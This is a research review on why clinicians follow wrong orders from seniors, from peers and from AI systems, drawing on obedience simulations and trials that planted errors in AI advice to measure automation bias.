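Both samples are small, but the fall from 95% to 11% is too large to be chance. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 77% to almost 100% for Hofling's result and 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's. Rank and Jacobson changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues, and ran their study a decade later, so the two results alone can't show which difference mattered. The nurses' own explanations make some possibilities more likely than others.

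The change of caller is probably the weakest explanation. A nurse has more reason to obey a physician whose name she recognizes than to obey a stranger, so this change should, if anything, have raised compliance. It could also have lowered compliance somewhat, because a nurse can call a known physician back to check.

The use of a familiar drug is the explanation for the fall in compliance that best fits the interviews. Hofling's nurses either overlooked the dose or trusted that the doctor knew what he was doing with a drug they had never seen. Nurses who know Valium are more likely to notice an overdose and less likely to assume it's harmless. Familiarity could therefore have removed both reasons the nurses gave for complying, and might account for most of the fall by itself.

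Access to colleagues could have worked in two ways. Another nurse might know the maximum dose, or might agree that the order was odd and so make it easier to refuse. *Applying Classic Social Psychology Principles to Improve Healthcare Teams* summarizes older laboratory work in which people conformed less often when even one other person shared their opinion. This is reasonable support for the second explanation, but the experiments used tasks such as judging the length of lines.

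There is therefore strong evidence that at least one of these factors matters in hospitals, but only weak evidence for each one individually. To separate their effects, researchers would need eight versions of the telephone call, one for each combination of caller, drug and company. Testing 20 nurses with each version would mean deceiving 160 nurses.

### Trainees who watch a senior make a mistake

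Most later researchers have instead used simulations in which an actor or a real consultant makes a dangerous mistake in front of someone junior. The patient is a mannequin, so nobody believes that a life is at stake, but the participants have at least agreed to take part in a simulation.

The most informative of these experiments is *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021). It tested 59 Canadian students, 40 training as respiratory therapists (who manage patients' breathing) and 19 as paramedics. Each student came into a room where an actor playing a senior doctor kept trying and failing to push a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe. The patient's blood oxygen kept falling, and the doctor brushed off every question and offer of help. The researchers counted only direct challenges, such as telling the doctor he had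 to stop or announcing that the student would now pump air into the patient's lungs by hand. They didn't count questions and hints, because a senior can easily dismiss them.

Of the students, 38 challenged the doctor and 21, or 36%, did not. Two observers who studied the videos concluded that every student had realized that the doctor was wrong and the patient was in danger. The result differs from Hofling's because the 21 students had noticed the problem and disagreed with what the doctor was doing, but still let him carry on.

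Compared with the students who challenged the doctor, who read the oxygen level aloud three times on average, those who didn't challenge him read it aloud about five times. One of them told him that the level was down to 70, asked how he was doing, offered to help the patient breathe, and moved back from the bed when he said no. *Facing hierarchy*, a study of eight trainee obstetricians whose supervisor made a harmful decision in a simulation, describes a similar habit and calls it messaging. The trainee reports the clinical facts without saying what should be done about them. Others in that study deliberately arranged the facts to sway the supervisor. Messaging is comfortable for a trainee because it raises the problem without a confrontation, but a determined senior can ignore it.

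When a student objected, the actor was supposed to reply, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." Some students backed away from the bed as soon as they heard it. A few turned it against him, including one who answered that "we're all responsible for the patient's condition". All 21 students who never challenged the doctor had heard the phrase, but so had 28 of those who did. The other ten, who were the boldest, challenged him before he could say it. Because of this, and because the actors didn't use the phrase consistently, the counts don't show how many students it silenced. To measure its effect, the researchers would have had to decide at random which students heard it.

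Students challenged the doctor more often when another actor played the patient's distraught sister, although the researchers had expected her to distract them and reduce the number of challenges. Of the 29 students who worked beside her, 25 challenged the doctor, compared with 13 of the 30 who worked without her. Among the respiratory therapy students, who accounted for nearly all of the difference, 17 of 20 spoke up with the sister present and 6 of 20 without her. Most of the paramedic students spoke up either way.

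The sister's script may explain this. She questioned the doctor as well as the student and worried aloud about the patient, so she may have acted as an ally rather than a distraction. If so, this is stronger evidence that company helps people resist than the comparison of Hofling with Rank and Jacobson, because the rest of the scene stayed the same. But the experiment wasn't designed to test allies, and her distress may instead have reminded the students that the patient was a person.

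The students had practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier, which probably raised the number of challenges. But the scene usually lasted less than two minutes, and some of the 21 might have acted if it had gone on longer. All the doctors were white men aged 40 to 60 whom the researchers had chosen for their authoritative looks. Violato and colleagues think that sex makes little difference to obedience in general but may matter in some settings, and they cite the simulation in *Gender, power and leadership* (Pattni, Bould and Hayter, 2017), which compared responses to male and female superiors.

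This experiment also relied on deception, though milder than Hofling's. The students thought they were in a study of personality and learning. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose, checked for discomfort and asked for consent again. They had also asked beforehand whether the students recognized names such as Milgram, and they discarded the data of one student who had guessed the real purpose. Researchers who study obedience have to screen for suspicion because anyone who sees through the cover story knows what the "right" behaviour is.

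Qualified doctors don't seem to do better than students. *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) tested trainee anaesthetists. A supervisor they had not met ordered them to give blood to a patient who had refused any transfusion in writing, on religious grounds. Most complied, and most did not question the order. The result is a little harder to interpret because the mistake was ethical rather than technical. A trainee might have complied out of deference, or because they believed that saving the patient's life mattered more than the patient's refusal.

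A 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues does not have that ambiguity. Simply Psychology rates it as the most trustworthy evidence on whether clinicians follow a senior's wrong order. In the study, 48 teams had to resuscitate a simulated child, and a confederate playing a senior physician ordered the wrong drug for the child's heart rhythm. Twenty-four teams followed the order. One might have hoped that teams would do better than individuals working alone, since several people could notice the mistake and object.

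There is strong evidence that many junior clinicians fail to stop a senior's error. The evidence that the senior's rank holds them back is weaker than it appears, because neither Sydor nor Violato and their colleagues had a comparison group in which a peer made the same mistake. People may be reluctant to interrupt anyone during a difficult task. *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, a survey of 81 trainees, did vary rank. It reports that 67% would probably speak to a nurse who broke sterile technique by accident, 57% to a senior radiologist and 56% to a fellow resident. So they were no more reluctant to correct the senior than to correct a resident. The trainees were only predicting what they would do, though, and an accidental lapse is easier to point out than a decision that the senior is defending.

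### A strict consultant and a friendly one

If rank does silence people, a senior who behaves warmly might make it easier for them to speak up. *Power and conflict* (Hayter, Everett and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 34 trainees in a simulated airway emergency. A consultant anaesthetist working with the researchers made clearly wrong decisions and gave each trainee four opportunities to object. The consultant followed a script that was strict and exclusive for some trainees, chosen at random, and open and inclusive for the others.

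The researchers scored each objection on a scale that runs from saying nothing useful, through hints and questions, to taking direct action. The median of the trainees' best scores was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the friendly one (p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). With only 34 trainees, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it doesn't show that the consultant's manner makes no difference.

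However, the scores were low in both groups. Violato and colleagues used the same scale to define a challenge and counted only its top two levels as direct. The highest score was 6.0, and at least three quarters of each group scored 4.5 or less. Even with the friendly consultant, most trainees seem not to have said plainly that the decision was wrong.

Sydor and colleagues found a similar result when they varied the atmosphere of the whole operating room. In some sessions the staff were formal and impersonal with each other, and in others they were informal and friendly. Most trainees did not question the transfusion even in the friendly sessions.

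Other evidence is more favourable to a warm manner. In Delaloye and colleagues' simulation, teams followed the wrong order more often when the senior physician came across as more hierarchical. But the researchers did not randomly assign that behaviour, and an actor may start to look more commanding when nobody resists his orders. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a 2026 review, reports that the senior physician's inclusiveness is the main predictor of how safe staff feel speaking on ward rounds. Many people probably need to feel safe speaking before they would stop a senior in an emergency, but feeling safe may not be enough.

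In interviews, some trainees also describe this difference. In *Medical residents’ perceptions of group biases in medical decision making*, one resident said that people go with the flow and don't argue, "for your peace of mind". Another said that some consultants want to listen and treat a resident as a physician. Evidence suggests that a senior's manner affects what juniors do, but the evidence that a pleasant manner is enough by itself is poor.

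One possible reason is that open fear of the senior explains only part of the silence. The Human Diver, a training company, quotes a hospital simulation in which researchers asked participants why they hadn't challenged a senior physician. In 37% of cases they had no answer. In 35% they had noticed that the plan conflicted with what they knew but decided not to raise it. Only 12% mentioned the physician's authority, and 8% said that senior physicians broke standard procedures every day. People don't always know why they stayed quiet, so these answers may understate the effect of authority. Still, making a consultant less frightening doesn't necessarily give others a reason to speak up.

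### Wrong answers from peers

People can give in to a group even when nobody orders them to and the right answer is easy to see. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after six to eight confederates had given the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence*, a recent replication, reports that Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those trials. Across 44 close replications by other researchers, the average was 25%.

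Tanya Beran, Alyshah Kaba and their colleagues in Canada brought this method into medical training. In one experiment, medical students practised drawing fluid from a model of a knee. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* reports that most of them put the needle in the wrong place after seeing needle holes there, apparently left by earlier students. Those earlier students were not in the room to disapprove of a different choice. The students probably took the holes as information about where to put the needle, which suggests that a clinician can conform without feeling pushed.

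In another experiment, medical and nursing students measured a patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, after confederates had announced false values. More than 95% of the students reported at least one false value, although they had already shown that they could take the measurements correctly. They also tended to choose a diagnosis that matched the false values.

The 95% counts anyone who conformed even once. If a student conforms a quarter of the time, as in the average Asch replication, the chance of conforming at least once in ten independent decisions is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A figure above 95% can therefore come from people who resist the group most of the time, so comparing it with the 5% of physicians who gave way to the nurse doesn't show that peers are nineteen times as persuasive.

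The same group's later study was closer to ward work and found much less conformity. *Observational Study of Conformity in Yet Another Medical Learning Environment* (2023) describes 42 pairs, each with a medical student and a first-year resident, who managed a simulated emergency patient. After about ten minutes, a senior physician who taught them came in, suggested a diagnosis or treatment that was possible but not the best, and left two or three minutes later. Sixteen pairs (38%) acted on the suggestion, though the researchers had expected more than 80% to do so.

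They offer several plausible explanations for the lower rate. The learners had company and a realistic patient to reason about, and they decided after the senior had left, so they did not have to disagree with him to his face. Another likely reason is that the researchers had told the learners at the start that the scene would involve uncertainty and pressures that might affect their decisions. This was more honest than Hofling's approach, but it must have put some learners on guard.

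The 38% could also be too high as a measure of conformity. No comparison group of pairs managed the same patient without a visit from the senior, and some of the 16 might have reached the inferior diagnosis on their own, since the suggestions were plausible. A psychologist and a physician scored the videos. In 12 cases, the psychologist could not tell whether the participant had conformed and left the decision to the physician.

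In every pair, the student did what the resident did. One student began to take off her protective clothing when the senior advised it, but stopped when she saw that the resident was keeping hers on. The researchers suggest that the person one step above may exert more pressure than the person at the top. If so, a registrar would put more pressure on a trainee than the consultant would. But the student and resident were treating one patient together and the resident usually led, so it would have been odd for the student to follow a separate plan.

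None of these experiments in medicine shows how the size of the majority affects clinicians. *Applying Classic Social Psychology Principles to Improve Healthcare Teams* summarises laboratory work and lists group size among the influences on conformity, along with the person's experience and confidence and whether there is a fact to check the answer against. Asch's groups had at least six members who all agreed. At a bedside at night there may be only two other people, and two colleagues may not have a third of the influence of six. There is fairly strong evidence that a wrong majority can sway health students, but none on how many colleagues it takes to sway a practising physician.

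### What to expect when a senior backs the AI

None of these experiments included a recommendation from an AI system, so the predictions that follow are inferences. In the sepsis simulation, the nurse told junior physicians to accept the unsafe dose and changed the minds of roughly 6% of those who had refused it. In the simulations where a senior made an error, 36% of people or teams failed to stop it in Violato and colleagues' study, 50% in Delaloye's, and a majority in Sydor's. If the consultant had told the junior physicians in the sepsis simulation to accept the dose, a reasonable guess is that between a fifth and a half of them would have let it through.

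The lower end of that range allows for differences between the studies. Unlike the physicians in the sepsis simulation, Violato's students had not committed to a decision beforehand, and the task was the doctor's rather than theirs. Noradrenaline is also an everyday drug in intensive care, and familiarity with the drug they were told to give is the most likely reason Rank and Jacobson's nurses refused. A junior physician should find it easier to resist giving eight times the normal dose of noradrenaline than a modest overdose of a drug they have rarely used.

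Other differences point towards the upper end. A consultant can argue from the details of the case, which the scripted nurse never did, and the junior physician may assume he has seen something she missed. Hofling's nurses made this assumption about a stranger on the telephone. The AI recommendation could strengthen the assumption, since the consultant and the system would seem to have reached the same answer separately, even if the consultant had only read it off the screen. It could also weaken the consultant's authority, because a dose he attributes to a computer is not quite his own order. The existing experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

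Losing the option to escalate may matter more than either. Junior physicians in the sepsis simulation relied heavily on asking seniors for help. If the senior is the one recommending the dose, the junior physician would be asking the person applying the pressure, and the patient is protected only if she stops the dose herself. A second consultant who has not seen the recommendation would be much better to ask.

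Judging by the 2023 study of student pairs, a consultant who gives his opinion and leaves may have less influence than one who stays. Once he has gone, trainees can quietly do what they think is right, but only if a person has to set the dose. If the AI system controls the pump, as in the question Festor and colleagues asked, a junior physician who disagrees has to stop it openly, and the consultant will find out.

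Researchers could test these predictions by rerunning the sepsis simulation with a consultant in place of the nurse and randomly assigning physicians to hear him endorse the AI's dose, propose the same dose as his own idea, or ask a neutral question. If the neutral question changed 6% of refusals and the endorsement changed 36%, about 30 physicians in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Testing whether the AI adds anything to the consultant's own authority would probably require far more physicians, because that difference is likely to be smaller.

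## Experiments on wrong AI advice with no one urging it

A colleague who argues for an unsafe recommendation makes a difference only if the clinician has already refused it. Suppose that a share f of clinicians accept such a recommendation without any encouragement, and that a colleague then wins over a share p of the rest. The share who end up accepting it is

f + (1 − f) × p

In the sepsis simulation, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, so f was 17%, and p was about 6%. Together these give a failure rate of 22%, so more than three quarters of the failures would have happened without the nurse. The unsafe doses were extreme, though, and experiments with less obvious errors have produced much higher values of f. Several of those experiments overstate how often the AI was responsible.

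### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, April 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

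Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors.

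The trial shows that physicians can still follow wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training that included how to criticize it. Its aim, according to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), was to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias. Everyone who took part had the training, so the trial can't show whether or how much it helped.

The 14-point drop probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the group with errors were sound. If those physicians did as well as the control group on the three cases with sound recommendations, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed ones. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The drop may have been larger still among those who read a wrong answer.

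However, the comparison also makes wrong advice look more harmful than it was, because the control group had sound advice, which presumably helped them with cases they would otherwise have missed. Suppose a physician would have got a case wrong by herself. In the control group, ChatGPT's advice corrects her and she counts as a success, but in the other group the same physician's error is attributed to automation bias. Without a third group that had no AI, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is harm from bad advice and how much is the absence of good advice.

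### When the wrong suggestion was hidden

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a trial in Spain that dealt with this problem better. Thirteen family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations, 260 in total, with a language model playing the patient. The researchers chose cases that were hard to diagnose. A separate AI assistant processed every conversation and produced a running list of likely diagnoses. Physicians could see the list in 140 randomly chosen consultations but not in the other 120.

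The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and in 29 of those (57%) the physician's first diagnosis matched the error. The assistant was also wrong in 47 consultations where its suggestion was hidden, and physicians made the same mistake in 19 of those (40%). At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway. The 57% figure therefore overstates automation bias, since displaying the suggestion accounts for only about eight of the matches.

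Physicians and the assistant can make the same mistake for reasons other than deference. An illness with vague or unusual symptoms can mislead both. The assistant also had only the conversation as a source of information about the case, so if a physician asked mainly about the heart, the assistant received mainly information about the heart. Any study that counts all agreement with a wrong suggestion as deference will include many of these shared mistakes.

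Even the eight are uncertain. The odds of making the AI's mistake roughly doubled when physicians could see it (adjusted odds ratio 2.08), but the 95% confidence interval, 0.89 to 5.19, includes no effect. To detect a difference of this size reliably, the researchers would have needed about 140 wrong suggestions in each condition instead of about 50, and more if all the data had come from the same few physicians.

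The comparison also isn't fully randomized. Cusacovich and colleagues randomized the consultations, but this analysis uses only those in which the assistant was wrong. The display could have affected whether the assistant was wrong, because it also prompted physicians with questions to ask. The assistant was wrong about equally often in both conditions (36% and 39%), so any distortion is probably small.

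Overall, after adjustment, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% of those without it. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its affiliations, so an independent replication would be welcome.

### Bad sepsis advice that physicians improved

Clinicians can follow an AI's treatment advice in part, whereas a diagnosis either matches the AI's or doesn't. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied the same kind of decision as the Imperial team, but with far more physicians and with advice from a working model. The model looks up similar past patients and recommends whichever combination of fluid and vasopressor had the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations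 seemed better than the original clinicians' choices, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex written cases each. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, and a panel of five specialists had rated them all. Each physician decided one case, chosen at random, without advice.

One group of physicians saw a single recommended treatment for their other cases. If they had always followed it, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time, but they did so 56.3% of the time. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

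The recommendation still influenced physicians, even though this result looks like a success for clinical judgement. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% when they hadn't seen it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Many instead chose a treatment one step away, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, which seems to have protected them from the poor advice. When the advice was poor, they chose a neighbouring treatment in 39% of decisions, compared with 26% unaided (p = 0.09). Those neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones.

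Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, and suggest that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. They may be right, but only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder. Another explanation is that the poor recommendations tended to be close to a good treatment, so a physician who compromised between the advice and her own plan often chose the right one. This wouldn't work with the extreme doses in the Imperial simulation, where even half of an eightfold overdose would be a fourfold overdose.

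Another group saw a list of treatments that the AI advised them to avoid. When the list was poor, physicians chose the treatments on it in 4% of decisions, compared with 16% when they had no advice. Some physicians rejected a good treatment because the AI advised against it. This would be hard to notice in a hospital because the final prescription wouldn't match anything the AI had recommended.

### Breathlessness, mammograms and brain scans

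A 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarized by Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, found that wrong advice lowers clinicians' accuracy. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

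The most striking figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms for suspicion of cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. As in the AI-literacy trial, the comparison is with correct advice rather than no advice, so the drop includes the loss of correct advice as well as any harm from wrong advice.

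Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour's team found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, as summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026). In a follow-up, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and the clinician decided whether to treat each condition. Where the AI was wrong, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without seeing its prediction and 50% of the time with it, which is the rate expected from random guessing. Everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may explain a little of the drop.

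In the same experiment, some clinicians saw no prediction when the AI was wrong, only a message that it was deferring to them. Their accuracy recovered only to 55%. They failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this.

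*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group of 30 readings probably comes from three people, so one suggestible or stubborn reader could have noticeably changed a group's result.

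### Why the rates differ so much

The table gives the error rate in each experiment, with what the comparison group saw.

| Experiment | Error counted | Comparison group saw | Rate in comparison group | Rate with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusacovich and colleagues | first diagnosis matches the AI's mistake | no advice | 40% | 57% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | wrong treatment decision | no advice | 38% | 50% |
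| Aneurysms, inexperienced readers | harmless scan not rated unremarkable | no advice | 37% | 77% |
| Aneurysms, very experienced readers | harmless scan not rated unremarkable | no advice | 37% | 37% |
| AI-literacy trial | first-choice diagnosis wrong | correct advice | 10% | 24% (half the advice was sound) |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | wrong grade | correct advice | 20% | 80% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | wrong grade | correct advice | 18% | 55% |

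Part of the variation comes from the choice of comparison. In the two largest experiments that compared wrong advice with no advice, wrong advice increased mistakes by 12 and 17 percentage points. These are probably the best estimates of how a wrong suggestion affects clinicians facing a difficult diagnosis, though the second is imprecise. The raw percentages in the last column are much higher because they include mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway.

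How obvious the error is must also matter a great deal. One measure of this is the share of unaided clinicians who make the same mistake. It was 40% for the wrong diagnoses in the Spanish trial and probably close to zero for the extreme doses in the sepsis simulation. No experiment described here varied only the obviousness of the error, so its effect is an inference from comparing different studies.

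Errors that researchers plant in AI advice may be easier to catch than real ones, because real errors may occur mostly in hard cases. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, interviews with clinicians suggested that the cases the AI got wrong were also much harder for people to judge. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that users defer more when a recommendation is difficult to check. If an AI system's mistakes are concentrated in hard cases, they will therefore tend to occur where clinicians are least able to notice them.

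A plausible error also changes how much a colleague's urging adds. If 57% of clinicians accept the recommendation unprompted and a colleague persuades 6% of the rest, the colleague adds less than three percentage points, for a total of about 60%. But a plausible recommendation is easier to argue for, and if the colleague persuaded 30% of the rest, the total would be about 70%. Clinicians who refuse a plausible recommendation may also be unusually confident and hard to persuade, but nobody has tested this.

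Clinicians probably also resist wrong advice better when they commit to a judgement before seeing it. The Imperial physicians prescribed a dose before they saw the AI's, so they had a decision of their own to defend. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, also recorded participants' judgements before showing them the AI's. Incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students. Accuracy fell far more among Dratsch's radiologists, who had not stated a position before they saw the suggestion, although they did a different task and the comparison was less favourable.

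There is little randomized evidence on whether it matters if physicians consult AI before or after forming their own opinion. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some physicians used AI as a first opinion and others as a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than with conventional resources. This result is for overall performance, so the average could hide an advantage for one order when the AI is wrong.

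Experience usually protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice, and the aneurysm study suggests how. Without AI, readers at all three levels of experience rated about the same share of the harmless scans as unremarkable, but the very experienced readers kept to their reading when the AI disagreed. This fits the sepsis simulation, where both physicians who gave way to the nurse were junior. Jabbour and colleagues found a similar pattern by length of training. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter.

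Experience doesn't always protect clinicians from wrong advice. Among the ten clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, those with more years of experience followed the AI more often, and average compliance was 86%. In an older analysis cited by Roy and colleagues, computer prompts for reading mammograms raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. Good readers have more to lose because a wrong prompt can only hurt someone who would have been right without it. Most of these experiments also measured only years of experience, which is not the same as skill at the task.

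The gap between assumption and evidence is widest for time pressure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, lists time pressure among the effects that make clinicians more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but there seems to be no trial that gave clinicians wrong AI advice under different time limits. In the closest experiment, the non-medical *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants followed a simulated facial recognition system more often when they were most rushed, but they were not significantly more likely to accept its errors. The system made few errors, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

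Time pressure probably makes a difference in hospitals. In *The PERFORM Study*, which did not involve AI, trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. People who know less of the answer have less basis for rejecting wrong AI advice, so the lack of time pressure in the sepsis simulation may have lowered f. But ample time does not guarantee that clinicians will resist wrong advice, since physicians in the AI-literacy trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still did not always resist it.

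The AI's apparent confidence may also matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes a wrong answer more convincing, but identifies no study that tested this directly. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that comes fairly close. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

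So physicians respond to a sign of doubt. But the traffic light was based on ratings from three other AI models, which makes it more like a second opinion than a change in how confident the AI sounded. Better evidence on stated confidence comes from radiologists who saw the AI's estimate as a probability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds that when the AI's estimate was fairly certain, radiologists revised their own estimates more if they had started with an extreme view that the AI contradicted than if they had started near the middle. Those with extreme views also had further to move, like the general practitioners who used the cancer calculator. Still, the result suggests that having a firm opinion doesn't stop someone from being swayed by a confident AI estimate.

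### Refusing good advice

A clinician who ignored every AI recommendation would never show automation bias, but would also lose the benefit of the correct ones. Some physicians come close to this. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, and others may not have known what to ask. More recent trials, including the one by Everett and colleagues, have found more favorable results for physicians working with AI.

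Studies of other tasks also found that clinicians sometimes reject correct AI advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed a small number of findings that the AI had correctly flagged. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), which tested a system that uses software tools to work through a case, reports physicians' trust in incorrect output at 23.9% and their distrust of correct output at 4.6%.

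A high refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people refuse good advice. A physician who refuses 90% of both bad and good recommendations cannot tell them apart. One who refuses 60% of the bad and 10% of the good is much more discerning, but would look worse in an experiment that showed her only bad advice. A simple measure of discernment is the refusal rate for bad advice minus the rate for good advice, which is 0 for the first physician and 50 percentage points for the second. In the sepsis simulation, it was 54 points (83% minus 29%).

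Cusacovich and colleagues' figures allow the same calculation, assuming that the assistant was right in every consultation they did not class as wrong. Physicians who could see the suggestion departed from it in 43% of consultations where it was wrong and 18% where it was right, a difference of 25 points. When the suggestion was hidden, their diagnoses differed from it in 60% and 36%, a difference of 24 points. Seeing the suggestion raised physicians' agreement with it by about 17 points, whether it was right or wrong.

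The physicians in that trial seem to have moved towards the AI's advice largely regardless of whether it was right. Their accuracy improved because the AI was right in more than 60% of consultations. With a worse assistant, the same behaviour could have made them less accurate. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly found that physicians' shift towards the exact recommendation didn't depend significantly on its quality. The physicians showed discernment only in the adjustments they made.

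Some clinicians are better at resisting wrong AI advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* gave physicians and medical students invented AI advice about middle-ear infections, and calculated one index for being misled and another for keeping a wrong diagnosis despite good advice. Values above 1 are bad on both indices. Medical students scored 1.4 and 1.1, and clinicians with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9 and 0.68. The experienced clinicians were harder to mislead and readier to accept a correction, so they weren't simply refusing to change their minds.

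A refusal to follow AI advice is most trustworthy when several people reach it independently. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined a tool that looks for broken bones in children with brittle bone disease. On 86 occasions, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the tool, and they were right on 76 of them. But the radiologists also agreed with each other more when they used the tool, with agreement per examination rising from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that increase is probably because more of them reached the correct answer, and some may be because they deferred to the tool. A physician who wants a colleague to check her refusal would do best to ask one who hasn't yet seen the AI's answer.

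## Advice from colleagues compared with advice from AI

When a physician asks a colleague about an AI recommendation, she has two opinions to consider besides her own. Her decision then depends on how much weight she gives each one and whether they agree.

The Imperial team compared advice from colleagues with advice from AI in a 2023 vignette experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. On a computer, 86 intensive care doctors read patients' records and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Each doctor treated 16 patients, the first four as practice. For the other 12, the screen showed the records alone or added the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation. Every doctor saw all four versions of the screen, each with different patients, so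 the team could compare the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient. The table gives the average change in dose compared with doctors who saw only the records.

| What the doctor also saw | Change in fluid (ml/hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.87) | 0.04 (p = 0.20) |
| AI dose | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.01) |
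| AI dose with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The paper concludes that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did, but the evidence for this is weak. Each p-value compares one condition with the records alone, and the paper reports no test of the AI against the peers. The effects of AI and peer advice differ by only 20 millilitres of fluid an hour and 0.01 micrograms of vasopressor, and chance could easily produce gaps of that size, judging by how much the changes varied. The team also counted a change in either direction as positive, so chance differences between groups of doctors added to the averages instead of cancelling out.

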